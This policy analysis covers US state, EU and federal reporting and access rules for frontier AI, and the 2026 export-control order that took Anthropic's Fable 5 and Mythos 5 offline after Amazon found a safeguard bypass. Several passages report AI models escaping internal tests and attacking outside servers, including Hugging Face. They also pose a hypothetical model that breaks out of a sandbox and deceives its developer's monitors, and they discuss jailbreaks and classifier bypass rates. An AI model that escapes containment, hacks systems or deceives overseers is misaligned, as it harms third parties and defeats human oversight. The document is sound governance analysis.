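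Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the office's staff to report informally to a White House office. Formally, they still report to NIST's director. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting softened findings while the evaluations stay private.

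## Disclosure required by law in California, New York and the European Union

UK AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose some information. The two state laws mostly make companies publish documents and send reports. The EU's law also lets officials ask further questions and examine a model themselves.

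### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company with billions in investment but little revenue is therefore exempt from most of them, however capable its model is.

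According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a Georgetown University database of AI laws, a large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
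- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses
- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones.

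A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. This gives published safety promises legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less or use loose wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its framework. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was partly about how to read an ambiguous sentence in the framework.

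The state gets little security information this way. A developer can redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to see that version, although the attorney general could probably subpoena it during an investigation.

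The reports that go directly to the state are exempt from California's public-records law, which removes one of the companies' main reasons for withholding information. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law has no such provision for the summaries about internal use, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. It is unclear whether national security agencies can get these summaries, which would probably be more useful to them than anything else California collects.

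Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large, and trivial for OpenAI or Google. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An executive may worry more about a public lawsuit for lying than about the fine.

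### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have not yet had to file anything under it.

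Amendments to the RAISE Act brought New York's law close to California's. Both states require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months and limits access to them, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

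New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days. The law firm Davis Polk lists the deadline among the notable differences between the two states' laws. A developer in New York therefore can't wait to finish its investigation before reporting. The first reports will contain more mistakes, but an agency that wants to warn other possible victims needs an early account more than a polished one.

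New York may also be better at following up on reports. They will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says that the office can write rules and add duties, such as requiring companies to report what they did after an incident. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes. But New York's fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

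### The EU AI Act

The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that a model will reach it. If the model is intended for the European market, this can give officials some warning before training ends, much as the Defense Production Act reports would have given US officials.

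Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as the Act is quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may slightly reassure a company's lawyers, but it would not stop a victim from suing.

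#### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice specifies documents and deadlines for meeting these general duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models from assessment before release to monitoring afterwards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the chapter promise to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which should estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk category. By the time they release a model, they must also give the office a detailed report on its risks, tests and safeguards. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it.

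The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of an incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can show compliance another way, which gives officials more work.

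#### The Commission's powers

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Article 91* sets out its power to request a developer's documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

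Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

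A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the Commission's powers in more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access can extend to the model weights, the computers that run the model and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. Developers must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. In an emergency, if the Commission has preliminary evidence of a breach, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. On paper, these powers go further than those UK AISI and CAISI have under their agreements.

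One clause of the regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This is meant to stop a company from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them, the kind of cheating that an insider described to Gladstone AI. But a developer's security team relies on logs to detect theft, and evaluators with access to model weights are an attractive target for spies. The regulation allows logs to be switched off only as far as a sound and confidential evaluation requires, and it makes outside experts follow security protocols. The Commission would still be wise to keep detailed logs of its own.

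Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

That is several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation, and large enough to matter to a company's board.

### One incident under three laws

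Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer that has signed the Code is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on the developer's own computers. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet and copies files from a small company's server. Repairs cost $200,000 and nobody is hurt. On 8 March the developer's staff discover the intrusion and see at once that their model was responsible.

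California would probably not get an incident report. Three of the four events that SB 53 counts as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and $200,000 in repairs is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count. If the model did not try to hide, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

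New York's amended law follows California's closely, so the answer would probably be the same there. In the EU, a cyberattack by the model fits the Code's five-day reporting category, but the Act may not apply to the test.

| | The model made no attempt to hide | The model also deceived the company's monitors |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no incident report | Report due by 23 March if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
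| New York | Probably no incident report | Report due by 11 March, probably on the same condition |
| European Union | Report due by 13 March if the Act covers the test | The same deadline and the same doubt |

The reports would also differ in content. On California's form, the company would give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. An official who read it would still not know how the model escaped. Under the Code, the company would report the chain of events, the harm, the evidence of the model's involvement and its own response. It would then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

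The US government would have no right to a report under any of these laws. It might hear from the developer, the victim, or California if the state had received a report to pass on.

#### Whether EU law covers internal tests

The doubt about the EU comes from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that the event probably fell outside the reporting duty because the escaped model had not been released. Küsters points out that the most demanding tests take place before release by definition, so the exclusion applies when a new danger is most likely to appear.

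The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its developer had a duty to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also think the incident was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The imagined incident involves only an unreleased model, so the Alliance's argument would not apply to it.

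A better argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that attacks a stranger's server is operating in those conditions, even if the developer never intended it to. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes a test meant to be contained. Küsters wants the Commission to settle the matter through guidance or a separate reporting channel. This would be quicker than amending the Act, though a court could reject guidance that departed too far from the Act's wording.

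### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes the model available to others, so the quarterly summary is the state's main source of information about internal use. If the company in the example treated the escape as part of internal use, the incident might appear in a summary at the end of March. It might instead appear in June, or not at all, because the developer decides what to assess and what to include.

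This is still an advance on the voluntary agreements, whose published terms don't specify whether developers must disclose internal models. A developer that tells the state nothing about a risk it has assessed breaks the law, and an employee who knows about the assessment may be able to report the omission. The summaries would be much more useful if the law required each one to name the most capable model in internal use and describe what it is used for. New York's office could perhaps add this requirement through its rulemaking power.

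European law is harder to interpret. The Act applies when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and lawyers can argue that heavy internal use amounts to putting a system into service. But the Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes does not count as on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for the company's commercial chatbot might or might not meet those conditions. Until the Commission or a court decides, a developer could keep its strongest model in-house and give the AI Office a full risk report only at launch.

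### What the authorities have done so far

Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined figures every year from 1 January 2027. No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public. That could mean companies are complying, or that the state has not looked closely.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

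Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked what protections, including physical security, developers use to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Britain and the United States seem to get little of this security information through their agreements. Virkkunen did not say which developers received the requests. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company can be fined for ignoring it.

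In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had requested information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Euronews named the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic and linked the requests to hacking incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and it had the power to ask for more. The subjects match those of the August requests, so Virkkunen may have been describing those and not a second round.

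Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission can probably avoid the dispute for now by asking about the companies' released models, whose security and monitoring the Act clearly covers.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report on two other incidents involving its agents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting this duty narrowly, which would be unsurprising while the wording is untested in court.

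The Commission has made threats but has apparently not carried them out. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of 24 November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had fined a frontier developer or ordered access to a model under Article 92.

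### European access to Mythos

The EU eventually got access to one of Anthropic's Mythos models, apparently by agreement. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, EU officials wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to examine it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in support of access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

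OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that month. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic then agreed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations try Mythos before a wider release, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements on the European side.

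ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA was testing within about a week of its release on 3 September. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the model's safeguards were on, the tests would show much less about what a thief could do with the weights.

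The five-month wait weakens the claim that legal powers guarantee access, but doesn't refute it. The Commission had no enforcement powers for most of that time, and Anthropic had a fair reason to want secure arrangements for a model that could find unknown flaws in other people's software. American restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models may also have contributed to the delay. The Commission has not said whether the powers it gained in August helped it reach the agreement. A company that knows a regulator can compel access has good reason to agree first, so the regulator may never need to issue a formal order.

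### Whether the recipients can use the information

None of the three recipients was set up to judge weapons information. California's emergency office works with federal agencies on terrorist threats, and some of its partners hold security clearances, but it would need far more expertise to judge an answer about warhead design. New York's financial regulator has considerable knowledge of cybersecurity but knows very little about pathogens. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so the AI Office would have to rely on France or another government for classified help, and that government might refuse.

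A developer could therefore tell California, New York and the European Union that its model gives "limited" help with a nuclear weapon, and none of them could easily check this claim. The National Nuclear Security Administration could, because it has the necessary classified information and has already tested Anthropic's models. California might forward a relevant incident report to the US federal government, but the federal government is much less likely to share classified test questions with the EU.

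Officials can assess much of the required information without secret knowledge. An ordinary security specialist can see that a developer lets 2,000 employees copy its model weights or took two months to notice an intrusion. Officials can compare a company's reports over time and ask why a test disappeared. They can also check whether a developer followed its own framework, an obligation that SB 53 makes enforceable. UK AISI's cyber tests show that a government body can measure models' hacking ability in simulated networks without revealing intelligence sources.

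The shortage of staff may be the more immediate problem. The Next Web reported that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The office has to cover copyright as well as security, and Euractiv reported that it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright in August alone. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the office must be able to evaluate offensive cyber abilities without relying on developers' claims about their own models. It complains that ENISA spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" for access to Mythos. Outside experts can fill some gaps, but the regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly protects against bias, but it may rule out some of the few people who know how to do the work.

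American developers have another way to withhold information from these governments. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and the Code lets companies redact information that national security law requires them to keep secret. The US government could therefore prevent state and European officials from learning about the models it uses for its most sensitive work. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it leaves those officials with the least information about some of the most dangerous uses.

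### Federal proposals and the attempts to override state laws

A federal law could send developers' reports to agencies with classified knowledge. Proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act, the Frontier Act and a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, which relies on evaluations by CAISI. CAISI can call on weapons specialists from other agencies, but it has a small budget and an acting director, and it would struggle to run a national system without much more money. A law that gave CAISI new duties but left it unable to publish its findings would also help the public less than California's law does.

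Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which already holds nuclear secrets, and to give the department material such as code and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The bill will expire if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

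Opponents of state AI laws have tried to prevent them altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he called for legislation to override them. The order could not repeal state laws, and Governor Hochul approved the RAISE Act eight days later.

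The best argument for a single federal law is that fifty states could set fifty different deadlines and definitions, leaving engineers to fill out forms while they deal with a live incident. So far this is mostly a concern about the future, because California and New York require the same public documents, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will easily meet California's. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

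Overriding the state laws without a federal replacement would harm national security as well as the states. The US government has had no compulsory reporting system for frontier AI since President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, and it has no power of its own to routinely collect the incident reports that California is allowed to send it.

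## The US order that took Anthropic's newest models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer in the world, three days after their launch. The department in effect took the models off the market without a law written for the purpose. The European Commission has the power to do this but has apparently never used it. Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards was. Lack of access was not the main problem, since Anthropic had been briefing officials on this family of models for more than two months.

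### What officials knew about Mythos

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview about two weeks before its announcement on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post through a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan a general release.

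No federal law required Anthropic to warn the government. But the company briefed senior officials on what Mythos Preview could do in cyber attack and defence before it let any outsider use the model, an Anthropic official said in Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The briefings included CAISI and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, though Platformer could not tell whether officials had accepted. By 19 April the NSA was using the model, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. This meant that at least one agency could check the company's claims itself.

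Anthropic and the government had more friction over who else should have the model. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in press reports denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the customer soon after the government asked it to.

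The White House first threatened export controls around this time, after learning that an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Relations looked better in public, where Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, described the expansion to about 150 new organisations as the result of several weeks of close work with partners including the US government.

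### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

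The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic's public statement three days later was also accurate but more reassuring, because the company repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and left out UK AISI's progress.

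Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a slightly different account, saying that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*).

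On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

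The government's own experts had apparently also lost access. An official told Defense One (2026) that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If that is right, the order cut off some of the people best able to determine how dangerous the model was.

### How a limit on foreigners closed the models to everyone

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without a public rule or hearing. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about named customers in China.

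The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before the company supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even to give a French engineer in its San Francisco office access to the models.

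The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic could comply at once only by turning the models off for everyone. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because many foreign nationals live in the United States.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for this risk. The letter relied on a regulation about such services and on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

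It is doubtful that either provision covers a chatbot. A Fable 5 user receives answers but never the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. The law firm also notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

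The department's best reply is probably that a foreign developer with access to Fable 5 could copy some of its technology by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a deemed export.

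Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had thought President Biden's reporting order was probably lawful, told Herrera and Nolan that this letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn it. But because a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic had only hours to comply, the letter worked whether or not a court would have upheld it.

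### Two accounts of the evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company was to blame for it.

| | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
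|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The government knew the date and did not object (Axios) | The government had made clear that this release would be the first test of June's executive order on AI (Fox Business) |
| The evidence | The government gave only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw, and other public models could do the same (Anthropic) | The NSA had seen Amazon's findings, which amounted to "proof" (Cai and Haslett) |
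| The company's response | Executives were easy to reach and never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) | Anthropic brushed off the first warnings (Fox Business) and was "overly confident" (Axios) |

Anthropic has the better public evidence about the flaw itself. It later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report, and several could find the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders with the report could repeat these tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She got the report from Anthropic, but her judgement is still worth more than an anonymous official's.

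But Anthropic's tests don't show how much of Fable 5's ability the bypass released. If weak models can find the flaws in Amazon's report, those flaws were too easy to measure this. A better experiment would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 mostly can't. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 60 of 100 such tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 10. If Fable 5 with the bypass solved about 10, an attacker would have gained almost nothing, but if it solved 55, the officials would have been right to worry. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither it nor the government published an experiment of this kind.

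The two sides also seem to have judged the bypass by different standards. Anthropic looked at what the model had produced so far. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. On that view, any hole in Fable 5's safeguards is serious because of what the model can do, even if the first output to get through is harmless. Both views are defensible, but almost no Mythos-class model could stay on sale under the officials' standard, since no developer knows how to make safeguards that nobody can bypass.

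The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists worries about Chinese access alongside Jassy's warning, and *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who also described those worries. Lutnick's legal argument about foreign military intelligence fits that concern better than it fits Amazon's finding. The people Amodei spoke to on Friday afternoon may have been at least as worried about the model's customers as about its safeguards.

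#### The testimony in July

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that the decision to send the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and that "is informed" letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments also examine licence applications submitted to the Bureau.

Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. CAISI may well have had useful results from before the launch, but less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and the letter, which left little time for anyone to test the new finding properly.

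Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the technical basis of the decision. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, asks who evaluated the model, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. A review by other departments might not have changed the outcome, but it would have given several experts a reason to ask the same questions before the shutdown.

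### What ended the controls

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that could not be bypassed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

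Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technical part of the settlement. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That is less absolute than it sounds. If one attempt in a hundred got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

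In practice the attempts would resemble each other, and making so many would probably attract the company's attention. Anthropic also says the answers that do get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse at coding after its return and complained that it would not answer basic biology questions. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier protects against something that anyone could already do with a weaker model, so the public probably gained little security from it.

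CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own experts praised the safeguards that had supposedly justified an emergency order. But CAISI has not published the tests, so the public knows its opinion only from Anthropic.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

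- to give chosen agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them
- to set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry

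According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, a condition that Anthropic's post does not mention.

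The second commitment would have helped in June, when Anthropic heard about the bypass from Amazon before the government did. Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction does not mention the company passing it on. But the commitment covers only "significant" jailbreaks and sets no deadline. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, so it could have withheld the same finding under the new terms. The commitments also don't include regular reports on how the company protects its model weights.

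#### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to settle which jailbreaks count as significant. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which experiment to run, but the argument would not have ended on 12 June, because someone would still have had to run that harder experiment. The published draft has no rule for combining the four scores and no score at which a government should act. The companies drafting it also sell the models, or access to them, so officials would be sensible to set that threshold themselves.

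### Promises made under threat

Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was in a poor position to bargain because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that hostility from the administration could have spoiled the sale. The pressure produced results within three weeks, including a public promise of earlier testing of future models. Some of this was not new, since the company had been giving CAISI early access for almost two years.

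Pressure can also make companies more careful about what they tell officials. The government knew how dangerous Mythos was largely because Anthropic had told it, and Anthropic had also told it about the 50 extra organisations. A rival could conclude that it is safer to say less about a strong model, or to describe its abilities more modestly. Officials would reply that they acted because of how Anthropic responded to a warning, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or a pause would have prevented the order. The distinction is fair, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on it when the government can act in an afternoon without having to show its evidence.

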